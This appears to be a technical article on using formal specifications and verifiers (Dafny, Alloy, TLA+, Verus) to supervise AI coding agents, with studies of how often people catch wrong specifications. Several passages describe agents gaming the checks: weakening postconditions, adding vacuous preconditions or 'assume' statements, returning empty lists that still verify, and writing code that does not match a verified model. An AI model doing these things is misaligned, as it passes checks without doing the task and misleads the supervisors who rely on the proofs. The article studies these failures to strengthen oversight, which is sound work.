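*Usability Barriers for Liquid Types* (Gamboa, Reese and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have built liquid types for Haskell, Java, C, JavaScript and Rust, and identifies nine barriers that developers face in using them.

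### Proving the contract for every input

Deductive verification drops the restrictions on the logic. It takes contracts like those of the previous section and tries to prove them for every input before the program runs. Dafny is a programming language with a verifier built in. `requires` introduces a precondition, `ensures` a postcondition, and `|s|` is the length of the sequence `s`. In Dafny, the running example can look like this:

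```dafny
predicate Increasing(s: seq<int>) {
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] < s[j]
}

method Insert(s: seq<int>, v: int) returns (t: seq<int>)  // body left out
  requires Increasing(s) && v !in s
  ensures Increasing(t)
  ensures forall x :: x in t <==> x in s || x == v

method Shared(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures Increasing(r)
  ensures forall x :: x in r <==> x in a && x in b
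{
  r := [];
  for i := 0 to |a|
    invariant Increasing(r)
    invariant forall x :: x in r <==> x in a[..i] && x in b
  {
    if a[i] in b && a[i] !in r { r := Insert(r, a[i]); }
  }
}
```

The two `ensures` lines of `Shared` are the whole specification. The second is the definition's "if and only if", written `<==>`, applied to every whole number x, including those in neither list. The program goes through the first list and inserts each new shared value in its proper place.

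The `invariant` lines are there for the verifier. The guide on Dafny's website explains that the tool cannot know in advance how often a loop will run, so the programmer has to supply a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the loop starts and after every pass. Here `a[..i]` means the first i values of `a`, and the second invariant says that `r` contains exactly the shared values found so far. For [5,3,2,8] and [3,2], `r` starts as [], is still [] after the first pass, and then becomes [3], [2,3] and [2,3]. Dafny proves the invariant in two steps:

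1. Before the first pass, i is 0 and `r` is empty, so the invariant holds.
2. If the invariant holds before a pass, it also holds after it.

Together these cover any number of passes. When the loop ends, `a[..i]` is the entire list, so the invariant has become the postcondition.

If we delete the second invariant, the program still computes the right answers, but Dafny reports that it could not prove the postcondition. It gives the same kind of message when the program is wrong, and the guide says the two cases can be difficult to tell apart. Gobra's *Loop Invariants*, a tutorial for a similar verifier, notes that there is no general recipe for finding the right invariant.

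Some proofs need further hints. Dafny's *Sequences* gives the example of joining three sequences, where the result is the same whichever two are joined first. The solver does not use this fact until someone states it in an assertion, which it can then prove. *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development* (Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that multiplies a price by a discount factor. Neither number can be negative, so their product can't be either, but Dafny failed to prove this until the developer added an assertion about the product. The solver cannot always decide statements that multiply two unknowns, so it relies on rules of thumb. These rules change between versions, so an update can also break a proof even if the program hasn't changed.

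The contract in the discount example was also weak, requiring only that the result not be negative. The method's name, `applyDiscount`, suggests that it should return the reduced price, but it returns the amount of the discount. For a price of 80 and a discount of 25%, it returns 20 rather than 60, and the contract allows either result.

Invariants and hints take extra work to write, but the supervisor doesn't have to trust them. Dafny proves each one, so an agent cannot get a false contract accepted by writing a wrong invariant. The supervisor can therefore leave them to the agent and read only the contract and definitions such as `Increasing`. The supervisor does have to trust whatever Dafny accepts without proof, which includes any `assume` statement and, in the code above, the contract of `Insert`, whose body is missing.

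Dafny uses only a method's contract when it checks code that calls the method. This makes large programs manageable, and it sometimes exposes a weak contract. In the guide, the contract of a correct absolute-value method guarantees only that the result is at least 0, so Dafny cannot prove that the absolute value of 3 is 3. But a weak contract is exposed this way only if other code depends on the missing condition. A collection of Dafny programs on Hugging Face includes a shared-elements method whose contract requires every result to be in both lists and forbids duplicates. Like the GPT-4 specification that Lahiri describes, it lacks the "nothing missing" clause, so a method that always returns an empty list would satisfy it for every input.

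Unlike run-time contracts, Dafny also proves that a program finishes, so an endless loop counts as an error unless the programmer has specially marked it.

### Searching a model up to a fixed size

Some faults come from how parts of a system interact or from the order of events. Refinement types do not naturally express rules about sequences of events. Domínguez and Spiwack wanted such a rule in their own code, to forbid adding a name to a set that already contained it. Lightweight formal methods can express these rules in their models.

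Alloy, which Daniel Jackson's group at MIT developed, describes a system as objects and the relations between them. Here is a model of folders on a computer, where each folder has at most one parent (`lone`) and no folder is its own parent:

```alloy
sig Folder { parent: lone Folder }
fact { no f: Folder | f = f.parent }
assert NoLoops { no f: Folder | f in f.^parent }
check NoLoops for 5
```

The assertion is that going from a folder to its parent, then to that folder's parent and so on, never leads back to the start. The last line makes Alloy look for a counterexample with up to five folders. Alloy can find one with just two folders, where A is inside B and B is inside A, because the designer has forbidden only the most obvious kind of loop.

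Five folders allow 3,125 arrangements under this model, since each folder has either no parent or one of the other four. Ten folders allow ten billion. Alloy translates the question into a large formula of true-or-false variables and passes it to a solver, which can rule out many arrangements at once. The search covers every arrangement within the bound, unlike a property-based test, which samples inputs at random, but it establishes nothing about larger arrangements. For example, if the designer forbade only loops of up to five folders, a five-folder search would find no fault, even though six folders could still form a loop. Alloy's users rely on the "small scope hypothesis", which holds that most design faults show up in small examples. This is a generalisation from experience, and a particular system can be an exception.

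### Two withdrawals from one account

TLA+, a notation by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, describes how a system changes over time. A state is an assignment of values to all of the model's variables. The model defines the possible starting states and the steps that can lead from one state to the next. Suppose an account holds 100 and two people each try to withdraw 80. The program handles each withdrawal in two steps. It first reads the balance, and then, if the balance it read is large enough, it pays out the money and stores the new balance:

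```tla
Read(w) == /\ step[w] = "read"
           /\ seen' = [seen EXCEPT ![w] = balance]
           /\ step' = [step EXCEPT ![w] = "pay"]
           /\ UNCHANGED <<balance, paid>>

Pay(w)  == /\ step[w] = "pay" /\ seen[w] >= 80
           /\ balance' = seen[w] - 80
           /\ paid' = paid + 80
           /\ step' = [step EXCEPT ![w] = "done"]
           /\ UNCHANGED seen

Conserved == paid + balance = 100
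```

The sign `/\` means "and". A name with a prime, such as `balance'`, stands for the variable's value after the step. This resembles code, but according to course notes from Northeastern University, TLA+ never changes a variable and only compares the values before and after a step. A third action, left out here, refuses a withdrawal if the balance it read was below 80.

`Conserved` is an invariant of the whole system: the money paid out plus the money left must equal 100 in every state. TLC, the standard checker for TLA+, begins at the starting state and tries every step that is possible, then every step possible after that, and tests the invariant in each state it reaches. Here it can find this counterexample:

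1. The account holds 100 and nobody has received any money. The sum is 100.
2. Withdrawal A reads the balance and sees 100.
3. Withdrawal B reads the balance and also sees 100.
4. A pays out 80 and stores 100 − 80 = 20 as the new balance. The sum is 80 + 20 = 100.
5. B, which still relies on the 100 it saw, pays out 80 and stores 20. The account has now paid out 160 and holds 20, so the sum is 180 and the invariant fails.

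Each withdrawal followed its own instructions. It read a sufficient balance, paid 80 and stored the balance it had read minus 80. A contract that checks a single withdrawal against the balance it read would therefore pass both times. Each withdrawal has two steps, so the steps of both can run in six orders. The invariant breaks in the four orders where both reads come first. Ordinary tests can miss these orders if they are rare on the real system, but TLC checks them like any others.

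The counterexample is also easier to read than the model. Someone who cannot read the notation can still follow the five steps and see that the bank has lost 80.

The fault disappears if reading and paying become a single step, so that nothing can happen in between. But the modeller has to decide what counts as a single step, and a wrong decision can hide the fault. If the original model had treated a withdrawal as one step while the code used two, TLC would have found nothing wrong. *A Simple Example*, a page on Lamport's website, points out this kind of problem in its first version of an algorithm that stops two processes from using the same resource at once. One line of the model reads two shared variables in one step, but the algorithm should read them separately. A single line of code can also take several steps. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare notes that if two parts of a program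 each run x := x + 1 at the same time, x may go up by 2 or only by 1.

The same method reveals unstated assumptions about order. In an example from Learn TLA+, one process writes to a queue and another reads from it, but the model does not specify which goes first. TLC reports an error because the reader may try to read from an empty queue.

### "Always" and "eventually"

Temporal logic describes whole runs, whereas an invariant describes single states. Its two basic operators are "always", written □ or `[]`, and "eventually", written ◇ or `<>`. For the bank account, `[](paid + balance = 100)` means the invariant holds in every state of every run, and `<>(step[A] = "done")` means withdrawal A finishes at some point.

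When the operators are combined, their order matters. For a warning light that blinks forever, the formula `[]<>(light = "on")` is true, because the light will always come on again. The formula `<>[](light = "on")` is false, because it requires the light to come on at some point and then stay on. *A Simple Example* uses the `[]<>` pattern to require that each process gets its turn infinitely often.

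Temporal logic can also express the rule that every request eventually gets an answer, written `[](requested => <>answered)`, where `=>` means "implies". No finite run of a program can refute this rule. But a model with finitely many states can run forever only by returning to a state it has already visited, so a checker can refute the rule by finding a run that enters a loop in which the request stays unanswered. It can then show that loop as the counterexample.

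A model normally allows a process to do nothing. Withdrawal A might then never take its next step, which violates "A eventually finishes" for a trivial reason. Modellers therefore add a fairness assumption, for example that a step that stays possible must eventually happen. If the real system does not schedule its processes fairly, the result does not apply to it.

### What the different checks guarantee

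The methods differ in what they examine and in how much of it they cover:

| Method | What it examines | What a pass covers | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property-based test | the real program | the inputs it tried | all other inputs |
| Liquid types | the source code | every input, for conditions within the restricted logic | conditions the logic cannot express, and anything assumed |
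| Dafny | the source code | every input | anything assumed |
| Alloy | a model | every arrangement up to the bound | larger arrangements, and whether the code matches |
| TLA+ with TLC | a model | every reachable state, for the chosen number of processes and values | larger systems, and whether the code matches |

A failure also means different things in different tools. A counterexample from Alloy or TLC shows that the model violates the property being checked, though the fault may be in the model rather than the design. A failed Dafny proof may mean only that a hint is missing. A concrete counterexample is much more useful to a supervisor who cannot read proofs, even though a successful proof would cover more.

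With a coding agent, the last column matters most for Alloy and TLA+. The agent could write a correct model in which each withdrawal is one step, verify it with TLC, and then write code that reads and pays in separate steps. TLC's output would not reveal the difference, because TLC checks only the model.

### Tying the model to the code

Conformance checking compares the real program's behaviour with what the model allows. In one version, the program logs its steps as it runs, and a tool checks whether the model allows each one. Suppose the corrected model treats a withdrawal as a single step, but the log shows A reading 100, B reading 100, and then both paying out 80. The model doesn't allow this sequence, so the check fails. In another version, a tool uses the model to generate sequences of operations, runs them on the program and compares the resulting states. This works like the stateful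 property-based tests of the previous section, with the model as the trusted program.

The result depends on what the log contains. If it recorded only the balance, the faulty run would appear as 100, 20, 20. This matches a run the model allows, in which one withdrawal succeeds and the bank refuses the next, so the check would pass. An agent that writes both the program and the logging code can leave out a needed quantity by accident, so the supervisor should ask for a log of every quantity the invariant mentions, here the money paid out as well as the balance.

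Conformance checking is still testing. If the two withdrawals never overlapped while the log was running, the log will fit the model even though the code contains the fault. Using the model to generate difficult orderings of events helps, provided the test can control when each part of the real program runs. A stronger guarantee requires a proof that every step the code can take corresponds to a step in the model. This is deductive verification of a whole system instead of a single function, and it again requires invariants and hints.

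## How a program can meet its specification and still be wrong

Even a proof that covers every input shows only that a program meets its specification. The program may still not do what the supervisor wanted.

### Sound and complete specifications

Let C be the set of programs the user would accept, and ⟦S⟧ the set of programs that meet the specification S. S is sound if C lies inside ⟦S⟧, which means that S rejects no program the user would accept. S is complete if ⟦S⟧ lies inside C, which means that S rejects every program the user would not accept. If S is both, the two sets are equal. Here are five specifications for the shared-elements function:

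| What S requires of the result | Sound? | Complete? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value is in it if and only if it is in both lists; increasing order | yes | yes | nothing |
| Every value in it is in both lists; increasing order | yes | no | a program that always returns [] passes |
| Nothing | yes | no | every program passes |
| The same as the first row, and it is never empty | no | yes | no program passes, because some lists share nothing |
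| The same as the second row, and it has at most three values | no | no | always returning [] passes, and the right program fails when lists share four values |

People usually notice an unsound specification, because a correct program fails the check and somebody investigates. An incomplete specification lets wrong programs pass, so no failure prompts anyone to look. Gaming happens among these programs, and a proof doesn't rule them out, because it shows only that a program satisfies the specification. If a supervisor replaces 100 random tests with a proof, programs that violate the specification on untested inputs no longer pass, but wrong programs that satisfy it still do. An agent can write one without trying to cheat, since a trivial program is often the easiest to prove against the specification.

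Researchers do not agree on what "sound" and "complete" mean. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms as above for its 1,006 programming problems with verified solutions, while *VerusEval* (2026) swaps them. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a specification with an existing program rather than with what the user wants. By that standard, a specification that an agent derives from its own faulty code can be both sound and complete, because it describes the fault exactly.

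### The program that always returns an empty list

It is easy to write the second specification in the table by accident. In Dafny, `==>` means "implies", so deleting the `<` from `<==>` in the previous section's contract produces this one:

```dafny
method Shared(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures Increasing(r)
  ensures forall x :: x in r ==> x in a && x in b
{
  r := [];
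}
```

The one-line program that returns an empty list satisfies the contract, and the proof needs no loop invariant. Both postconditions constrain only the values in `r`, so they are vacuously true when `r` is empty. More generally, if two lists share k different values, the result can include or omit each one, so 2^k answers meet the contract and only one is right. With ten shared values, 1,023 of the 1,024 permitted answers are wrong.

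The GPT-4 specification that reviewers had labelled strong has this gap. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) takes a correct Dafny program with the same kind of contract and deletes the `if` block that adds values to the result. The program then always returns an empty list, and Dafny still verifies it.

A specification can use "if and only if" and still be too weak. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 specifications for AI models to implement. One is meant to describe sorting a list and removing repeats. It requires that x is in the result if and only if x is in the input and occurs exactly once in the result. If the result is empty, both sides are false for every x, so the condition holds. A model submitted a program that returns the empty list, and the proof checker accepted it. The requirement about repeats should have been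 a separate condition. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions by hand and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak.

A specification can also be vacuous because it has no postcondition. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve the HumanEval problems in Dafny, using a prompt from an earlier study that contained an example. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny still proved the properties it always checks, such as that the program finishes, but nothing about whether the answers were right. The example in the prompt had no postcondition either, and the model probably copied its form.

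### A discount that could be 20 or 60

The `applyDiscount` method from Mugnier and colleagues returns the amount of the discount, where a shop may expect the reduced price. For a price of 80 and a discount of 25%, it returns 20, while the reduced price is 60. Its contract allows both results because it rules out only negative ones. The published listing also shows a postcondition that the contract lacks. Under that postcondition, the result for a positive price must not exceed the price unless the percentage is 0.

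Even with that postcondition added, both 20 and 60 pass, because at a 25% discount the two conditions only require the result to lie between 0 and 80. At a 0% discount, the added condition doesn't apply, so a result of 500 would pass.

A shop that wants the reduced price needs `ensures res == x - x * percent / 100.0`, where `x` is the price and `res` is the result. The existing code doesn't meet this specification. But Mugnier and colleagues describe the method as calculating a percentage of a number, so whoever wrote it may well have wanted that percentage, 20, rather than the reduced price. A verifier can't determine which was intended, but a person can decide from a single example, unless the discount is 50%, when both readings give the same number.

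### Weak points of each formalism

A missing clause lets wrong programs through in any formalism. Each formalism also has weak points of its own:

| Formalism | How else a wrong program can pass |
|---|---|
| Contract checked at run time | The program changes its inputs before the check, or someone has switched the checks off |
| Property-based test | The generator never produces the inputs that expose the fault |
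| Refinement type | An `assume` replaces a proof, or a helper such as `elts` has a trivial definition |
| Deductive verification | The precondition excludes awkward inputs, or the proof rests on an unproved or contradictory assumption |
| Alloy or TLA+ | The model leaves out the faulty step, the search stops at too small a size, or the code does not follow the model |

Adding a precondition makes a specification look stricter but lets more programs pass. Huang and colleagues write the condition for accepting an output y on an input x as Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, y). If the precondition is false for x, the implication is true whatever y is, so the program may return anything. For example, if an agent adds the precondition that neither list contains a repeated value, the program that wrongly counts copies meets the specification, as long as it sorts its result. A narrow generator has the same effect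 without any visible precondition. In Hypothesis, adding `unique=True` to the two list generators hides this fault.

In the extreme case, a precondition excludes every input. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, part of the documentation for a commercial verifier, gives the example of a rule that requires x > 2 and x < 1 and then asserts something about a function. No x meets both requirements, so the rule passes for any function. A run-time contract with this mistake would fail on the first call, and Dafny would report an error as soon as other verified code called the method, but a proof of the method in isolation gives no such warning.

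Contradictions in a specification can be hard to see. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, describe a search function whose contract Dafny assumes without proof. The contract guarantees that the function returns a position i, strictly between two given positions, where the list contains the number sought. This looks reasonable, but a search for 47 in [42, 43] between positions 0 and 1 cannot satisfy it, because no whole number is strictly between 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Dafny proves that the list has 45 at position i. Allowing i to be 0 would not fix the contract, because it would still guarantee finding 47 in a list that does not contain it.

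An agent can also assume what it has to prove. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) shows a model's attempt at a function that should report whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The model wrote a loop that looks right, then added an `assume` stating that every number is below the threshold. Verus, a verifier for Rust, accepts an `assume` without proof, so it would have accepted the function even with the loop deleted, though the function would then report yes for every list. Some of the Dafny users interviewed by Mugnier and colleagues used assumptions legitimately, as placeholders that they later replaced with proofs.

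If nothing connects an Alloy or TLA+ model to the code, ⟦S⟧ contains every program, including the one with the faulty withdrawals.

Finally, an agent that can edit the specification can weaken it until whatever program the agent has written satisfies it. The crudest edit replaces a postcondition with `ensures true`. Deleting the `<` from `<==>`, which changes "if and only if" to "implies", is harder to spot in a long list of changes.

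### Scoring a specification against altered outputs

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, proposed a way to measure soundness and completeness with tests alone, before anyone has written the program. Each test is a pair of an input and its correct output. A specification is sound with respect to the tests if it accepts every pair. To measure completeness, a tool changes the outputs so that they are wrong and counts how many of the altered pairs the specification rejects. If T₁ is the set of altered pairs and T₂ the set of those that the specification rejects, then

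> completeness = |T₂| / |T₁|

where the bars stand for the number of pairs in a set. Take the lists [5,3,2,8] and [3,2], whose correct result is [2,3], and five altered results:

| Altered result | With "implies" | With "if and only if" |
|---|---|---|
| [] | accepted | rejected |
| [2] | accepted | rejected |
| [3] | accepted | rejected |
| [3,2] | rejected, wrong order | rejected |
| [2,3,8] | rejected, 8 is not in both lists | rejected |

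The specification with "implies" scores 2/5, and the one with "if and only if" scores 5/5. The accepted results also show what is missing, and someone who can't read the formula can judge them.

The score depends on the tests, however. Suppose the altered results for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] are [], [2,2], [3], [1,2] and [2,3]. The specification with "implies" rejects all but the empty list, so it scores 0.8 (four out of five). A supervisor who saw only that score might think the specification was nearly finished, although it still permits a program that always returns an empty list.

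Specifications for provers often contain conditions that a computer cannot execute, so Lahiri has Dafny check them by proof. The tool replaces the body of the method with a fixed output and tries to prove the postcondition. The proof can fail because Dafny needed a hint, even if the postcondition holds. Lahiri argues that this is unlikely, because Dafny has already completed nearly the same proof for the correct output.

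The tool could handle 64 of the 153 specifications in a hand-labelled collection. Most scores agreed with the labels, with strong specifications above 0.66 and weak ones below. The GPT-4 specification for shared elements was wrongly labelled "strong" and scored 0.6, and at least two other "strong" labels were also wrong. One was for a specification of the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that no difference exceed the result, so any large enough number would pass. In a few other cases the tests were wrong. One gave the cube of 5 as 25, so a correct specification failed it.

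Xie and colleagues used altered outputs on a larger scale, after a coding agent had written most of their specifications and experts had reviewed them. Their tool translates a postcondition into an ordinary program and runs it on wrong outputs, which come mostly from faulty versions of the solution. It could translate 85% of the postconditions, and people reviewed the rest by hand. This process exposed 60 incomplete postconditions. One was for a task that asks for the first and last position of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The postcondition didn't rule out other negative positions, so [−9, −8] passed.

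Altered outputs reveal a gap in a specification only if they resemble the mistakes it permits. In one task from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), the program has to form pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification instead required that the two numbers not both be even. That condition rejects (2, 4) but accepts (3, 6), so the gap shows only if some altered output contains a pair like (3, 6). The method also assumes that the outputs it treats as correct are right, which only the user can confirm.

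### Checks that must fail

A supervisor can also test a specification on programs known to be wrong. For the shared-elements function, these could include one that always returns an empty list, one that always returns [2] and one that counts copies. If any passes, the specification or the generator needs work. This requires no knowledge of logic, but it covers only the mistakes somebody thought of.

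Amaral and colleagues automate the idea with a tool that makes small changes to a Dafny program and reports those that still verify. They ran it on 794 programs, examined 284 of the reported changes by hand and found five weak specifications. The yield was low for the effort, partly because many small changes do not affect a program's behaviour. Such changes should still verify, so a person has to distinguish them from changes that reveal a gap in the specification.

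Several verifiers can check for contradictory assumptions by inserting `assert false` at various points in a program. No consistent set of assumptions implies "false", so this proof should fail. If it succeeds, either the assumptions contradict each other or the program can never reach that point. Dafny (2023) describes a method that needs less computation, which records the facts each proof used and warns if they were contradictory. This catches the search for 47 but not the empty-list program, whose assumptions are consistent.

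The same records can reveal code that the specification does not constrain. Tomb and Joshi describe a search procedure with no postcondition. Dafny proves that the procedure never reads outside the list, but the proof would hold whatever its `return` statements returned, and the tool can report this. However, a line counts as constrained if at least one change to it would break the proof. In a shared-elements program with the "implies" contract, the line that adds a value to the result counts as constrained because adding a wrong value would break the proof. The tool therefore gives no warning about that line, even though the proof would still hold if it were deleted.

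### Banning assumptions and locking the specification

Assumptions are easy to ban because they use only a few keywords. Verus's `--no-cheating` option rejects both `assume` and the markings that make Verus trust a function without checking its body. Some projects need assumptions, for example about an unverified library. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* therefore compares the assumptions before and after the model's work and rejects only new ones.

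Even with a ban, the proof depends on the verifier, the compiler and the software that runs the finished program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes tests of a version of the zlib compression library that had been proved correct in Lean, another language with a proof checker. Large numbers of generated inputs exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proof did not cover.

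Bursuc and colleagues prevented edits to the specification by letting the model fill in only marked gaps and inserting its text into the original file. They anticipated that a model could still comment out the specification between two gaps by opening a comment in the first and closing it in the second, but no model tried this. Where an agent edits whole files, someone has to compare the specification before and after. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), at least two researchers independently did this for each function.

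A lock has to cover everything the specification refers to. Locking the type of `shared` achieves little if the agent can redefine `elts`, as does locking a test if the agent can edit its generator. Locking also preserves any mistake already in the specification. Users often discover what they want while the agent is building, so they need a way to change the specification. The agent could propose changes for the user to approve, but then the user has to judge the new wording.

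Vempaty and colleagues tested several of these safeguards together. Their system keeps specifications in a separate file, requires at least one postcondition to refer to a definition in that file, and runs the examples from the task description. On two sets of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified solutions (11%) and 229 of 1,545 (15%) still failed hidden tests. Incomplete specifications are a likely cause, but some failures may come from errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust.

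In the second set, 1,316 solutions passed both the verifier and the hidden tests, but only 535 of them also passed the checks on their preconditions and postconditions, which included altered outputs. The other 781 programs may well be correct now, but if an agent later breaks one while editing it, the verifier may accept the broken version.

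## Experiments on whether people can tell a right specification from a wrong one

Supervision through specifications depends on people noticing when a specification is wrong, but in experiments they often do not. They accept wrong specifications more often than they reject right ones, and they feel about equally sure either way.

### 86 programmers judge 52 postconditions

In the most direct test, Kaufman and colleagues asked 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, to judge postconditions that AI models had written. The researchers took 26 functions from HumanEval and chose one correct and one incorrect postcondition for each. Each participant got ten items, each showing a function, its plain-language description, a postcondition and usually a comment explaining the postcondition. Participants could assume that the function was correct. They said whether the postcondition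 accurately described what the function did, how completely it did so, and how confident they were.

Here, a postcondition counted as correct if it was sound, meaning it never rejected a right output, and incorrect otherwise. A sound postcondition counted as correct even if it also accepted wrong outputs.

The programmers approved 73.9% of the correct postconditions and 51.0% of the incorrect ones, so their approval was only weak evidence that a postcondition was correct. Their average confidence stayed between 3.98 and 4.14 out of 5 whether or not the postcondition was correct and whether or not their answer was right, so a team could not use a reviewer's confidence to decide which approvals need a second look.

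People who caught an incorrect postcondition took 123 seconds on average, while those who missed it took 97. For correct postconditions, people took about the same time whether their answer was right or wrong. Longer reading may reveal more faults, or people who suspect a fault may spend extra time confirming it.

Kaufman and colleagues designed the experiment to test comments, and the gap between right and wrong postconditions surprised them. The gap is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. They suggest that people may be inclined to accept AI output, or that refuting a logical statement takes more thought than confirming it. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because every postcondition came from an AI model.

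### The shared-elements item

One of the 26 functions was the running example, and it produced the widest gap of all. With the variable names of the earlier contract, its two postconditions look like this:

```python
# the "correct" one
assert (all(x in a and x in b for x in result)
        and result == sorted(set(result)))

# the "incorrect" one
assert result == sorted([x for x in a
                         if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])
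```

Of the people who saw the first, 92% rightly called it correct. Of those who saw the second, only 10% rightly called it incorrect.

The second postcondition goes wrong when the first list repeats a shared value. For [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], the right answer is [2], but it fails because the expression in square brackets collects every 2 in the first list, which gives [2,2]. A result of [2,2] also fails, because 2 then occurs twice in the result and the expression collects nothing. Only the empty list passes for these inputs, so an agent that kept changing its program until this check passed could end up returning an empty list.

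The "correct" postcondition also accepts an empty list for any input, because it contains the "nothing extra" and "strictly increasing" clauses of the earlier contract but lacks "nothing missing". The 92% were right by the experiment's definition, but a supervisor who approved this postcondition would have approved a program that always returns []. Across the experiment, people rejected 26% of correct postconditions, and they may have rejected some of these because of real gaps.

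The participants' completeness ratings give some evidence on whether they notice gaps. For correct postconditions, Kaufman and colleagues compared the ratings with the share of faulty programs that each postcondition would catch. The rank correlation was 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They conclude that developers have an intuitive sense of completeness, which seems generous because the correlation, though statistically significant, is weak.

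The shared-elements item is also an extreme case. Kaufman and colleagues published figures for five functions, the three with the widest gaps and the two with the narrowest:

| What the function does | Correct version judged rightly | Incorrect version judged rightly |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the elements two lists share | 92% | 10% |
| Tells whether two strings of brackets can be joined so that they balance | 18% | 82% |
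| Tells whether any two numbers are closer than a threshold | 77% | 18% |
| Tells whether three numbers are whole and one is the sum of the others | 82% | 75% |
| Finds the largest even number in a range | 61% | 60% |

The pattern reverses in the second row, where most people rejected a correct postcondition. The postconditions got only about 14 judgements each on average, so the figures for single functions are rough, and the 10% could be one person out of ten.

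### Comments, experience and ways of reasoning

Plain-language comments explaining the postcondition made no significant difference to accuracy overall, although Kaufman and colleagues had predicted before collecting data that they would help. The study compared items without a comment to items with four kinds of comment: exact, stricter than the postcondition, weaker than the postcondition, and wrong in both directions. Exact comments made no significant difference either. People spent longer on items that had a comment.

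Under-specified comments, which leave out a condition, did some harm. For the shared-elements item, the comment covered sorting and membership in both lists but omitted uniqueness. People judged 54% of items correctly with under-specified comments and 63% without any comment. That difference was not significant, but the one between under-specified and exact comments was (p = 0.037). This is fairly weak evidence, because the researchers did not correct for comparing several kinds of comment. Confidence rose more clearly, from 3.99 without a comment to 4.25 with an under-specified one. An agent that leaves out a condition when explaining its own specification may therefore make its supervisor more confident but not more accurate.

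Programming experience did not predict accuracy, nor did skill in Python, practice in writing assertions or use of AI tools. The form of the postcondition mattered more. People did better on postconditions that checked a type or an arithmetic equation and somewhat worse on those containing "if … then". These comparisons were exploratory.

To find out how people reach their verdicts, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging five postconditions each. Comparing the postcondition with the description clause by clause seems to have worked best. For example, several people noticed that a condition about whole numbers was missing because the description mentioned it. This works less well when the clause is there but subtly wrong. One AI-written postcondition for the threshold function compares pairs of numbers only `if i != j`. Because `i` and `j` are values,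 not positions, the condition also skips two equal numbers at different places in the list, so the postcondition rejects the right answer for [2.0, 2.0]. Yet the condition looks like a sensible way to avoid comparing a number with itself.

Trying an input by hand would reveal this. People used a failing example in 18 of the 29 cases in which they judged a postcondition incorrect, but in 14 of those 18 they were confirming a verdict they had already formed. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and seven of those 12 were wrong, compared with four of the other 38. This may be because people fall back on intuition when an item is hard.

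A computer could have caught the incorrect postconditions by running them against the functions on random inputs. For the shared-elements item, the lists [0,0] and [0] are enough to expose the error. But this requires a program known to be right, which a person supervising an agent usually does not have.

### How much a review at these rates improves a batch

Suppose 100 specifications go to a reviewer who performs like the average participant, and 10 of them are wrong:

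| | Accepted | Sent back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 66.5 | 23.5 | 90 |
| Wrong | 5.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| Total | 71.6 | 28.4 | 100 |

About 7% of the accepted specifications are wrong (5.1 of 71.6), down from 10% before the review. The review also sends back nearly five right specifications for every wrong one.

An approval multiplies the odds that a specification is wrong by 0.51/0.739, or about 0.69. If half of the batch were wrong, 41% of the accepted specifications would still be wrong. If reviewers made their mistakes independently and all had to approve, it would take seven of them to reduce the share of wrong specifications from 10% of the batch to below 1% of those accepted, and they would unanimously approve only 12% of the right ones. Real reviewers would do worse because they tend to miss the same faults, as nine in ten did with the shared-elements item.

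The assumed rate of ten in 100 is plausible. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a set of 300 reference problems for the proof language Lean, each with a program and its specification. One author, who had experience with Lean, checked every problem without AI help and could record an error only with a test case that exposed it. The review confirmed errors in 21 problems, and an attempted proof revealed one more, so 22 problems (7.3%) had errors. Ten of the 23 errors were in the programs, so the share of faulty specifications was lower. Specialists had prepared these problems with care, and nobody knows how many errors the reviewer missed. Automatic scoring of Lahiri's hand-labelled collection found two contradictory specifications, caused by copying and pasting, that the human labellers had overlooked.

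The wrong specifications in this calculation are unsound, and unsound specifications tend to be discovered later anyway. The experiment did not measure how often people approve incomplete specifications.

### Temporal logic in a robot game

Two experiments with temporal logic come closer to measuring whether people notice gaps. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) used signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and numerical conditions to "always" and "eventually". Robotics researchers often describe such formulas as easy for people to interpret. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims, and none had tested them on people other than the authors.

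The participants judged formulas that constrain how a robot moves in a simple game on a grid. Here is a made-up example. The robot wins if it reaches square (4,4) within 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent, who stands still on (2,2). The specification is:

```text
EVENTUALLY from time 0 to time 30 (X = 4 AND Y = 4)
AND ALWAYS from time 0 to time 30 NOT (X = 2 AND Y = 2)
```

This specification keeps the robot off the opponent's square but allows the squares next to it, so the robot can obey the specification and still lose. However, someone who pictures a sensible route will find that the robot wins.

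A formula was valid if at least one route satisfied it and every route that satisfied it led to a win. The second condition is completeness, applied to routes instead of programs.

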